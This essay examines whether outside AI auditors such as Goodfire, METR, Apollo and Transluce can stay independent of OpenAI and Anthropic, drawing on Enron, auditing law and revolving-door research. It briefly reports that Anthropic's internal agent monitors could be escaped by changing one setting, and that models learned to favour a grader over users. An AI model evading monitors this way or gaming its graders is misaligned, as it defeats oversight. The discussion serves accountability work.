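According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. The acquisition price under consideration was at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, also from The Information, says the talks covered a possible acquisition or partnership. Mowshowitz relays the report that Goodfire declined to sell because it thought it could be more valuable without a sale.

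On 16 November OpenAI named Goodfire as one of the four embedded assessors in its programme. Some researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) criticised the programme for its narrow access. Goodfire agreed to embed interpretability researchers and use its own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. The main aim is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". OpenAI's researchers are the primary audience and will use the findings to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

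An audit needs a claim that the auditor could find to be false, and people outside the company who rely on the finding. Apollo's pilot has such claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert oversight. Goodfire's stated task is to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training, and OpenAI is both the source of the questions and the main recipient of the answers. That is consulting, with some publication. Mowshowitz similarly writes that it "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". But OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents all four organisations as independent evaluators of its models and safeguards.

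Consulting may well do more for safety than an audit would. An engineer who finds a faulty probe during training can help fix it the same day. But it becomes a problem if OpenAI cites Goodfire's involvement as outside confirmation that its models are safe. It is also a problem if Goodfire later reviews a monitor it helped build, which an accountant would call self-review.

Goodfire's owners reportedly turned down billions of dollars, which suggests that they won't do whatever OpenAI wants. If they had sold to OpenAI, Goodfire's researchers would have become its employees and could not have been outside auditors. As a separate company, Goodfire can work for several developers, each of which has a reason to care whether its findings are honest. It also has other sources of income. According to Goodfire's *Customer Stories*, AI companies and other businesses already use its platform in live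 systems, and its partners include the Mayo Clinic and Arc Institute, a biology research organisation. These relationships add to what DeAngelo would call its bond.

This is a reasonable argument, but refusing one offer doesn't rule out another. Suppose, for illustration, that Goodfire is worth $2.5bn on its own and $5bn to OpenAI, and that publishing a damaging finding would cut the chance of a new offer from 10% to 5%. The expected cost to its shareholders would be 5% of the $2.5bn difference, or $125m, which is probably far more than any fee for the pilot. However, a buyer that wants to understand its models may pay more for a team that finds faults others missed. That gives Goodfire a reason to report faults to OpenAI privately, but less reason to publish them.

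Anthropic's investment in Goodfire also doesn't cancel out OpenAI's interest. An outsider could suspect Goodfire of being too hard on OpenAI because it competes with Goodfire's investor, or too easy on it because it is a potential buyer, and can't tell which pressure is stronger. If Goodfire reviewed Anthropic instead, the problem would be simpler, since accounting rules treat a client's significant stake in its auditor as a threat to independence.

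Goodfire's findings at OpenAI are therefore best read as expert advice. They may be excellent, but an auditor with no stake in the platform should repeat any measurement that OpenAI relies on for a public safety claim. Readers could also judge the work better if Goodfire stated what OpenAI pays it and promised not to discuss a sale until some time after the pilot.

### What Enron paid Arthur Andersen

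The best-known case of an auditor that also advised its client is Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron until Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25m for its audit and $27m for other work. Andersen's other work included advice on transactions it later had to judge. In 2002 a committee of Enron's board led by William Powers found that Andersen had billed $5.7m for advice on deals with Chewco and the LJM partnerships, which Enron used to keep debts and losses out of its accounts.

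Andersen noticed some of Enron's problems. In its audit for 1997 it proposed corrections of $51m, almost half of Enron's reported profit of $105m, then let the company leave them out as immaterial. It reasoned that 1997 had been an unusually poor year and that the sum was small compared with normal earnings. In 1999 the lead partner, David Duncan, told Enron's audit committee there was a high risk that others would disagree with some of the company's accounting. In his notes, which a US Senate subcommittee published, he wrote that many of the practices "push limits".

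In February 2001 a group of Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an internal email about the meeting, they discussed Enron's aggressive transactions and the possibility of fees reaching $100m a year. They considered whether fees of that size would look bad, and thought the nature of the fees mattered more than the amount. They decided to keep Enron. The next month, after Enron complained, Andersen took Carl Bass off its Enron work. Bass was an internal accounting specialist who had objected to some of Enron's methods.

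In November 2001 Enron corrected its accounts for 1997 to 2000, cutting its reported profits by more than $500m. Joseph Berardino, chief executive of Enron's auditor, Andersen, testified that Enron had withheld information about Chewco, so the audit failure was partly due to missing information. Andersen was convicted in 2002 of destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

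The case closely fits the quasi-rent account, since the partners had seen a figure for future fees when they decided to keep the client. But it can't show that the consulting was to blame. Without the consulting, Andersen would still have had audit fees of $25m a year to protect, and the $51m correction dates from several years before the consulting fees that later drew criticism.

### The limits on non-audit work

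The US Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 201 bars an accounting firm from selling certain services to a listed company it audits. The banned services include bookkeeping, valuations, internal audit, legal services, management functions, and the design of financial information systems. The firm may still sell other services, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves them in advance.

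EU Regulation 537/2014 has its own list of services that auditors may not sell to the listed companies, banks and insurers they audit. It also caps fees for permitted non-audit work at 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. If Enron's 2000 audit fee had been its three-year average, the cap would have been $17.5m, compared with the $27m it paid for non-audit work.

A similar rule for interpretability would start with services that create the evidence an auditor later checks. A company that designs a developer's deception probe, trains its sparse autoencoder or runs its monitoring platform should not review claims based on them. Under this rule, Goodfire could not audit monitors it supplied, but could audit a developer that had never used its tools. The EU's percentage limit would transfer less well, because the limit would be zero for an auditor that, like Transluce, does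 not charge for the audit.

The rule shrinks an already small pool of qualified auditors, since many of the most capable have built tools for a developer or published with its staff. A ban on reviewing one's own work excludes fewer of them than a ban on any past work for the developer would.

### Do consulting fees make auditors lenient?

Researchers could study this question properly only after 2001, when US companies began to disclose what they paid their auditors. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, used the first disclosures, from about 3,000 companies. Companies that bought more non-audit work from their auditors showed two possible signs of lenient auditing. They had larger discretionary accruals, the part of accounting adjustments that business conditions do not explain, and they more often met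 or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts.

Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) re-examined the question in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* with a sample of similar size. They adjusted for company performance, because unusually good or bad performance can itself make accruals look abnormal, and found no systematic evidence that non-audit fees made auditors more lenient. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied 1,158 companies in financial distress and found no significant association between how much auditors earned from other work and their willingness to issue going-concern reports.

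Corrected accounts are a more direct sign of a failed audit. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) compared companies that corrected their accounts with companies that did not. Congress had just restricted auditors from designing financial systems and doing internal audit work for the companies they audit, but fees for these services were not consistently associated with corrections. Companies that paid their auditor more for tax work had fewer corrections, perhaps because what the auditor learned from that work improved the audit, but companies that paid more for miscellaneous services had more corrections.

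This record gives little support to the claim that consulting fees usually corrupt audits, but it doesn't show that the fees are harmless. Companies choose how much advice to buy, and well-run companies may buy more of some kinds. Accruals are also a crude measure of an auditor's leniency, and a few disastrous cases would hardly move an average across thousands of companies.

Most of these studies also relate an audit to fees paid in the same year, although an auditor who wants more work has reason to care about future fees. *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality* (Causholli, Chambers and Payne, 2014) found signs of weaker audits before the Sarbanes-Oxley restrictions at some companies that went on to buy more services from their auditor. A reviewer checking an interpretability auditor's independence should therefore ask about proposals and negotiations as well as invoices. The talks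 between OpenAI and Goodfire would not have appeared in either company's list of past payments.

The case for limiting non-audit work in interpretability therefore rests less on proof of harm than on outsiders' distrust of an auditor who checks its own product. Outsiders also can't test whether that distrust is fair, because interpretability has no record of corrections comparable to restated financial accounts. Limits would have a drawback, since building a developer's tools might help an auditor understand the developer's models, as tax work may have helped accountants understand their clients. A developer can keep much of that benefit by having the toolmaker explain its work to a separate auditor.

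### How much may come from one client?

Accounting bodies also limit the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client, whatever work the auditor does for that client. The thresholds below apply to listed companies and other public-interest entities, except the last, which comes from the consulting policy of the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, set out in *We are committed to transparency*.

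| Rule | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| IESBA code | Above 15% for two years running | The firm considers having an outside accountant review the audit before it gives its opinion. After five years it must normally step down |
| EU Regulation 537/2014 | Above 15% in each of three years | The client's audit committee discusses safeguards and decides whether the firm may stay, for two more years at most |
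| UK Ethical Standard | Regularly above 10% | The firm must resign |
| FAR.AI's policy | 10% from all for-profit developers combined | FAR.AI accepts no more such revenue |

These figures are conventions, and an auditor at 16% is not measurably more biased than one at 14%. Their main purpose is to make sure dependence is discussed before it grows. FAR.AI's version is much stricter than the others because it combines money from all developers and includes money from charities that act on their behalf.

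Capping the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client makes it harder to support independent auditors with developers' fees, because each auditor needs several clients. If all clients pay equal fees, six provide 16.7% of the auditor's income each and seven provide 14.3%, so a 15% cap requires at least seven clients. A 10% cap requires at least ten. The minimum rises when fees are unequal. If one client pays twice as much as each of the others, the auditor needs 13 clients to keep the largest client's share below 15%.

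Even on a generous count, there are too few leading developers for an auditor to meet the fee caps easily. In February 2025, METR listed eight companies with published frontier safety policies, including Amazon, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. An auditor that worked only for these companies would need seven of them, paying equal fees, to meet the 15% cap, and could not meet the 10% cap even with all eight. If one auditor worked for nearly all of them, its blind spots would affect nearly every review in the industry.

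An auditor with too few developer clients to fund its budget under a cap can make up the difference with income from other sources. If each of k developers may provide at most a share c of the budget, other sources must provide at least 1 − kc of it. An auditor with a $10m budget and four developers as clients would need at least $4m from elsewhere under a 15% cap and $6m under a 10% cap. Under FAR.AI's rule, it would need at least $9m however many developers it worked for.

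A cap can also miss dependence within part of an organisation. Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so Andersen would have passed every test in the table that used the whole firm's income, but Enron mattered far more to the Houston office and to the partner who ran the account. The UK standard partly addresses this. If a firm does not share profits as a whole, the standard looks at the part of the firm that determines the lead partner's share of profits. An interpretability auditor with a large consulting arm could report low fee dependence while one team gets most of its income from a single developer, so the reviewer should calculate the share for that team too.

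A new auditor may get all its income from its first client. A strict cap on the share of income from one client, applied from the first day, would leave the work to organisations that already have other funding. It makes more sense to give new auditors a fixed period to come below the cap, as in IESBA's code.

### Where else the money could come from

An auditor can look for customers beyond the leading developers. Goodfire works in medicine and biology, METR has a contract with the European AI Office, and Apollo has one with the UK institute. Government contracts can put pressure on an auditor if a ministry wants to promote a national AI company, but the developer under review cannot cancel them. Levies on developers and pooled funds could also keep an auditor's income from depending on any one developer's goodwill.

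Philanthropy is the main alternative in use, and METR's $71m shows that it can raise large sums. METR needs the money because, as Elizabeth Barnes writes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, it must compete directly with AI labs for talent in order to follow their increasingly complex safety arguments. But relying on gifts also saves the developer the price of the audit, so FAR.AI charges for-profit developers market rates where practical to avoid subsidising them with charitable money. Both policies are defensible, but they conflict. Charging makes the developer pay but ties the auditor to it financially, a dependence that METR avoids at its donors' expense by refusing fees.

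Donors can have ties to developers as well. METR's supporters include people and funds acting on recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose largest funder has been the investor Jaan Tallinn. In 2021 Anthropic announced that Tallinn had led its first major funding round, worth $124m. A developer's investors can therefore have ties to an auditor that takes nothing from the developer, though this is not evidence that Tallinn has tried to influence METR. METR's ban on gifts from frontier developers' employees would not, as worded, cover investors or former employees who still own shares. People who care enough about AI safety to fund auditors often invested early in companies that promised to take it seriously, so a ban on all such donors could cost auditors a lot of money.

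Some donors have no financial interest in the result but prefer one answer. A foundation that gives money because it fears AI may prefer a report that a probe failed to one that it worked. An auditor who depends on that foundation has a reason to be too harsh. The inequality also applies here, with the donor in place of the client.

The list of income should show the same details for large donors as for large clients, including how much of the auditor's budget they provide, what holdings they have in AI companies and whether they can stop paying. An auditor is freer with several unconnected donors on multi-year agreements than with one donor who decides each year whether to give again. If a donor with shares in the developer provides more than 15% of the auditor's income, the reviewer has as much reason for concern as if the developer had paid the money itself.

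## Checking who moves between auditors and developers

An auditor that takes no money from a developer may still send in a reviewer who worked there last year. Interpretability auditors can hardly avoid hiring such people, because outsiders have so little access to the leading models that many researchers learned the work at the developers. Developers often pay partly in shares, and Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding everyone with equity in a frontier developer could leave too few qualified auditors. Brundage worked at OpenAI until October 2024. The Information reported that during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

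People often use the term "revolving door" for several different situations, which need different rules.

| Situation | Main risk | Rule that fits |
|---|---|---|
| A former employee audits old colleagues | Trust takes the place of checking | A gap before the person may audit that employer |
| An auditor checks research they took part in | They defend their own result | A permanent bar on reviewing that work |
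| An auditor hopes for a job at the developer | They avoid upsetting a future employer | Stepping aside once talks begin, and a second look at recent findings if they leave |
| An auditor holds the developer's shares | An unfavourable finding costs them money | Selling the shares or staying off the review |

All four can apply to one person, such as a researcher who built a developer's deception probe, kept shares after leaving and may want to go back. Whoever arranges a review should therefore ask each proposed team member for a work history, a list of co-authors, any shares or options they or their partner hold, the agreement they signed on leaving a developer, and any discussions about a job in the past two years. Work histories and co-authors are mostly public, so those answers can be checked, but shares and job discussions are much easier to hide.

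### Former employees and old colleagues

Evidence on how former colleagues treat each other comes from the SEC, the US securities regulator. Its staff send comment letters to companies whose filings look incomplete or doubtful, and a company may have to amend its filing. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that companies using a lawyer who had worked at the SEC had about 32% lower odds of amending their filings than companies using other lawyers. If half of the other companies amended, about 40% of those with a former SEC lawyer would have. Shares of companies with a former SEC lawyer also did better after the letter, by 3.9 percentage points relative to what the researchers would have expected.

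The results came from lawyers who had left the SEC more recently, which the researchers attribute to familiarity with colleagues still there. That supports a cooling-off period, a required gap before someone may deal with a former employer or client. But lawyers who left recently also know the SEC's current practice better, and good advice could help a company avoid an unnecessary amendment. The study doesn't show how many years the advantage lasts.

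The closest parallel in interpretability is an auditor's former employee who joins a developer and then argues with old teammates about a failed replication. A former developer employee who becomes an auditor may be too ready to believe a friend at the developer who says the auditor used the wrong layer. Some left the developer on bad terms and may be too harsh. Former developer employees can also be the most useful members of the audit team, because they know which tests the developer tends to skip.

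### Auditors who check their own research

A cooling-off period does little to make an auditor independent of a result they helped produce, since it is still their own work three years later. Apollo Research faces a version of this problem in its OpenAI pilot because the two organisations jointly researched training against scheming. If Apollo finds that OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert oversight, that could reflect badly on methods Apollo helped to study.

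However, research partners can evidently publish results that are unflattering to one of them. The joint work with OpenAI also showed that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users ask for or what OpenAI's leaders say they want.

A ban on all past collaborators would have excluded Apollo entirely. A narrower rule would bar people only from reviewing claims that bear on their joint work. For example, people who worked on the earlier papers could examine whether models attempted subversion during internal use, while colleagues who had no part in those papers judged the training. That may be hard to arrange with a team of six, and colleagues may be reluctant to contradict each other. In that case, an outside researcher could repeat the measurements relevant to the joint work.

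### Does hoping for a job make auditors lenient?

The evidence is mixed on whether credit analysts go easy on companies they hope will hire them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the former congressman Barney Frank took the stronger view that the idea of criticising a company and then hoping it would hire you "goes against what we know about human nature".

*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) examines credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. An analyst might rate a company highly because it had improved, so the study used other agencies' ratings of the same company as a benchmark. Real improvement should raise both ratings, so a rise in the departing analyst's rating relative to the benchmark suggests inflation. The study found such inflation before analysts changed jobs. It affected the future employer's ratings but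 not those of other companies the same analysts covered, which makes it unlikely that these analysts were simply generous raters. Market measures of credit quality also indicated that the inflated ratings had become less informative.

Stock analysts show a similar pattern. In *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts*, Lourie (2019) found that in the last year before analysts joined a company they covered, their earnings forecasts, target prices and recommendations for that company were biased in ways that suggested they were trying to please it.

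The evidence on SEC lawyers is different. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of accounting misrepresentation between 1990 and 2007. A lawyer who wants a job at a private firm might go easy on its clients, or might pursue cases aggressively to show their skill. Overall, the evidence favoured aggressive enforcement, though there was some evidence of leniency.

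About a third of the lawyers went to private law firms, according to The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. An early version of the research measured toughness by the share of losses the SEC collected as damages, the likelihood of criminal proceedings and the likelihood that the SEC would name the chief executive as a defendant. IR Magazine's *Companies defended by former SEC lawyers may suffer greater penalties, study shows* reports that all three were higher when the lawyer later joined a firm that defended clients against the SEC.

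These measures cover only cases the SEC brought. *Dangerous Liaisons*, a 2013 report by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that the research ignored decisions to drop investigations without charges. This gap is serious because dropping a case may be the easiest favour to grant and the hardest to detect. The researchers acknowledged in Accounting Today's *SEC Revolving Door Not a Problem, Study Finds* that their results describe averages and that individual lawyers may have favoured future employers. They also had no data on people the SEC hired from industry, and hiring from industry is the more common worry about interpretability auditors. Talented lawyers may also both win bigger cases and get better jobs, so the hope of a job need not have changed their behaviour. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, called the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive.

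The two groups also moved to different kinds of employers. The credit analysts went to companies they had rated, which gain from a high rating. The SEC lawyers who entered private practice went to law firms, which can charge clients more for a lawyer with a record of winning.

Elisabeth Kempf studied analysts at the rating agency Moody's, some of whom later joined investment banks whose securities they had rated. Her *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) explains that banks may hire analysts in return for favours, but may also hire them for their expertise, which rewards accuracy. She found that the prospect of a bank job could make analysts more accurate. According to ProMarket's *Revolving Doors in the Private Sector*, analysts who moved rated their future employers' securities no differently, on average, from other securities, but their ratings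 of those employers' securities became less accurate in their last year at Moody's.

A simple calculation can reconcile these results. Suppose an interpretability auditor could work for any of n developers. Publishing a real fault demonstrates skill and raises the chance of an offer from each by a, but it embarrasses the audited developer and lowers the chance of an offer there by b. The expected number of offers changes by

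n × a − b.

If a is 0.02 and b is 0.06, publishing raises an auditor's expected number of job offers by 0.04 when there are five possible employers and lowers it by 0.02 when there are two. Once the auditor is seriously considering only the audited developer, n is 1 and publishing lowers the expected number by 0.04. A general hope of working in the industry can therefore make an auditor stricter, while talks with one company make the same auditor more lenient. This would explain why the problem shows up in the last year.

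The calculation assumes that other developers can see the finding and recognise good work. If the report stays confidential, only the audited developer learns what the auditor found, and n is again 1. The size of b also depends on who does the hiring. The head of an interpretability team may want to hire the person who found the fault, even if the company's lawyers do not.

An auditor should therefore leave a review as soon as job talks with the developer begin, even informal ones. Relying on the auditor to report the talks is risky. US brokerage rules required stock analysts to disclose that they were seeking or had accepted a job with a company they covered. Lourie describes in Hedge Fund Alpha's *The Revolving-Door of Sell-Side Analysts* how he checked hundreds of reports by analysts who later joined such companies and found no disclosures. The developer should also have to report its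 approaches to the auditor's staff, so that talks stay hidden only if both sides fail to report them.

Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, US law has required a credit rating agency to disclose when an analyst leaves for a company they helped to rate, and to review the analyst's earlier work. When an employee leaves for a developer they audited, an interpretability auditor could similarly ask someone else to repeat the main measurements from that employee's final year. This should not take much work if the auditor has kept the code, test cases and recorded activations.

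### The KPMG inspection leak

People who change jobs can also take confidential information with them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects a sample of each large accounting firm's audits. In 2015 KPMG, which had done badly in these inspections, hired an inspector from the board who brought confidential information, including which KPMG audits the board planned to examine. KPMG also hired one of the inspector's colleagues, who got later plans from a board employee who hoped for a job at KPMG.

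Before the inspectors arrived, KPMG staff used the plans to revisit finished audits and alter the records. The scheme came to light in 2017 after a KPMG partner reported it. In 2019 the firm admitted the facts and paid the SEC a $50m penalty, which also covered cheating by its staff on internal training exams.

A one-year gap would have delayed the first two hires, and their information about coming inspections would have gone out of date. The gap would not have stopped the person who leaked plans while still at the board. An interpretability auditor has similar secrets, such as which kinds of lie it will use to test a probe and when it will make an unannounced back-check. A developer that learned the test cases could adjust the probe to catch them. When someone leaves for a developer, the auditor should replace any tests that person has seen. It should also limit who sees the full set, since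 a job offer may come months before a resignation.

### The one-year rule in US auditing

Section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act sets a cooling-off period for moves from an auditor to its client. An accounting firm may not audit a listed company if the company's chief executive, controller, chief financial officer, chief accounting officer or anyone in an equivalent post worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the current audit began. The cooling-off period does not apply to a junior accountant who takes a junior post at the client, or to a partner who never worked on that client's audit.

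The rule might not have helped at Enron, because its chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, joined from Andersen in 1991, ten years before the collapse.

Section 206 bars the firm from doing the audit but lets the individual take the job. This approach could suit AI well because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, where courts generally refuse to enforce noncompete agreements. Under a similar rule, a developer that hired its lead auditor to run its safety team would have to use a different audit firm for the next year. The rule would need to cover the heads of safety and interpretability, along with anyone who approves the developer's published safety claims.

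Section 206 does not cover people who move from a client to its auditor. The SEC and the accountants' ethics code generally bar these people from auditing accounts for any period when they held an influential post at the client. In interpretability reviews, the closest equivalent to the audited period is the model. Anyone who helped a developer train or test a model would stay off reviews of claims about it, however long ago they left. The parties would have to decide whether this extends to later models built from the same code or data.

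### Shares and exit agreements

Equity in a developer gives an auditor a direct stake in the result. Suppose a lead auditor kept $3m in shares from a previous job at the developer. An unfavourable report that lowers the share price by 1% would cost the auditor $30,000, and one that delays an important release and lowers the price by 10% would cost $300,000. Requiring the auditor to wait a year after leaving the developer would not reduce either loss if the auditor still held the shares.

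Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit and disclose any indirect holdings, such as an index fund that includes the company. Other team members could keep their equity but would have to disclose it. This is a sensible compromise for a small field, but it depends on the lead making the important decisions. In an interpretability review, a specialist may set the threshold or decide why a replication failed. Anyone with that much discretion should meet the same standard as the lead. The proposal also doesn't cover direct shares in competing developers, which could make an auditor too harsh.

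Brundage and colleagues point out that shares in a private company can be hard to sell at short notice. An auditor who can't sell them could give them away irrevocably before the review starts, or work only on reviews of other developers.

An exit agreement can restrict what a former employee says even after they have sold their shares. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* recounts that, from at least 2017, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. It threatened to cancel the vested equity of those who refused, or to prevent them from selling it, and for some this equity was worth millions of dollars. OpenAI later promised not to cancel vested equity and to release former staff from agreements that bound only the employee. *OpenAI Fallout* notes that outsiders could not tell whether everyone had received the release, because people still bound by an agreement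 could not say so. A reviewer should therefore ask to see the release and treat a lasting promise not to criticise the developer as disqualifying.

### Terms for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. Where a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, they would let a recent employee work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task, but not lead the audit. A former member of a developer's infrastructure team might show the auditors how to extract activations, then leave before they choose a threshold. A subcontractor could still do all the real work while someone else leads in name only. Brundage and colleagues accept that risk and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing. The report could also list who made each of the main decisions.

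OpenAI's protocol for its embedded assessors, published on 16 November 2026, covers both conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. The protection such terms give depends on how long they last, whether they also cover people who left OpenAI to become assessors, and what happens to a finding if someone breaks them. A term that covers only the embedded staff would not apply to a director at the assessing organization who edits the report while discussing a job at OpenAI.

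The developer may also have a say in who does the work. Transluce says OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce embeds and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI has good reason to check anyone who will see its internal models. But it has little reason to reject an assessor who is too friendly to the company, and it could use this power to reject a known critic. The auditor should do its own conflict check first and publish the number of people the developer rejected, with the reasons if those people agree.

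Anthropic's requirement that its evaluators hold no equity in the company is simpler to apply. It does not deal with friendships or future jobs.

### One year or three?

How much a cooling-off period limits the choice of reviewers depends on how many people are available, which nobody has counted reliably. Suppose 50 people outside the developers could lead an interpretability review, and 30 of them left five developers over the past three years, with two leaving each developer every year.

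| Cooling-off rule | People left to review any one developer |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| One year, former employer only | 48 |
| Three years, former employer only | 44 |
| One year, all developers | 40 |
| Three years, all developers | 20 |

In this example, a three-year gap that applies only to the former employer excludes fewer people than a one-year gap that applies to every developer. But it excludes more people from reviewing a particular developer if most leavers come from there. If half of the leavers came from one developer, the three-year rule would leave 35 people to review it, and some of those would hold its shares, have written papers with its staff or be busy with other work.

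The SEC evidence that people who left recently have the most influence doesn't show whether one year is enough. After three years, though, a former employee may know little about how the developer works now. A three-year gap from the former employer still seems worthwhile for lead auditors, provided enough candidates remain. Brundage, for example, could have led a review of OpenAI from October 2025 under a one-year rule, but not until October 2027 under a three-year rule. One year is more reasonable for the rest of the team, and people who left more recently could do narrow technical tasks.

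Auditors who want to join a developer are a harder case, because a long gap could put people off auditing. Strict conflict rules may have had a similar effect on Wall Street. After US reforms in the early 2000s separated stock research from investment banking, 31.1% of the star analysts who left investment banks' research departments went to hedge funds and other investment firms, compared with 24.1% before, according to the Cato Institute's *Regulations and Brain Drain*. The reforms also changed how banks could pay analysts, so the figures do not isolate the effect of career restrictions. Still, an audit organization that imposes a one-year gap should consider paying departing staff during it.

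### Training new auditors

A larger pool of auditors would make strict rules easier to adopt. Brundage and colleagues suggest that policymakers who require audits should monitor whether there are enough auditors and consider training programmes if there are not. Universities and government institutes can do much of the training on open-weight models, which were enough for Cooney's team to find a faulty threshold. Students could practise by trying to reproduce published results, including some to which the teacher has deliberately added a mistake.

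Practice on open-weight models cannot fully replace practice on proprietary models, which may be much larger and run on unfamiliar software. Trainee auditors would need supervised time on real reviews, ideally at several developers so that they don't adopt one company's view of the work. If a university relies on a developer for grants or computing time, its students would also depend on that developer to some extent.

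Keeping auditors may be as hard as training them. If a programme trains 15 auditors a year and a third of its working auditors leave for developers each year, the number levels off at 45, because 15 then leave each year. Cutting the departure rate to a fifth would raise the number to 75 without training anyone extra. Higher pay would help, as would permanent research posts that let auditors publish their own work as well as check other people's.

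## Reducing dependence on future access to the models

Trainee auditors need time on real reviews, which only a developer can grant, and experienced auditors need the developer's permission to begin their next study. Even an auditor who takes no fee, holds no shares and has no former colleagues at the developer may therefore hesitate to tell it that its probe catches only 73% of deceptive answers.

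### Access as payment in kind

An auditor checking a deception probe needs access to the model's internals and time with engineers who know how the probe was built. The developer provides both free of charge. METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners that have provided it with "access and tokens".

An auditor could pay for the tokens, but only the developer can grant permission to study an unreleased model. Apollo Research argues that meaningful external testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. If so, an organisation like Apollo cannot do its main work without a developer's consent.

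Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, warn that evaluators may soften their findings if they depend on the developer for future work. The developer can usually apply this pressure without making a threat, by letting an agreement lapse, offering an older model next time or answering questions more slowly. If an auditor on a six-week visit has to ask four questions one after another, and an annoyed engineer takes a week to answer each, only two weeks remain for the work. While there are so few developers, an auditor can do little to reduce Q, the value of the access it stands to lose. Most remedies therefore try to lower t, the extra chance that being candid will lose the auditor that access.

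So far, developers do not seem to have cut METR's access in response to its blunt reports. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, one flaw was that the monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so an agent could escape them by changing a single setting. METR published its findings, and seven months later Anthropic gave it much broader access. OpenAI also invited METR back after METR helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

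This is encouraging, but a developer wants to know about a gap in its monitoring and can often close it quickly. Anthropic fixed another of the faults within 24 hours. It would harm a developer far more if an auditor found, just before a release, that a published safety claim was false. METR is also one of the best-known evaluators, so people would notice if a developer dropped it, a protection that a new organisation with three employees doesn't have.

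### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees began working at Anthropic in October, with company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require some redactions, a right it describes as narrow.

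Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and tell the public what they conclude from it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates how much a developer with a right to redact can remove. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not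 discuss.

Readers therefore learned what METR thought but could not check most of the reasons. Redactions can also make a report less candid, because each one is negotiable. An auditor who wants to keep a graph may agree to milder wording elsewhere, and readers of the published report will not know that this happened.

OpenAI's agreements, announced in November, are shorter. The table compares two of them with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

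| Arrangement | Length | What may follow | What the auditor may disclose about refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No announced end date | Continued access | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | OpenAI expects to "deepen" its relationships with assessors | The limits of its work, including statements OpenAI declined to confirm |
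| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A fuller assessment, intended for early 2027 but not finalised | What extra access it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions |

OpenAI also plans two assessments by METR. The first covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the second would test OpenAI's monitoring. According to the announcement quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI and METR have only "preliminarily agreed" to the second, so METR may have to report on the training run before it knows whether the second assessment will go ahead.

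Transluce has the clearest right to report refusals. It can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant each one, but the public will see the list of requests. However, Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so if an evaluation failed on the newest of these, the public would not learn of it from Transluce. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

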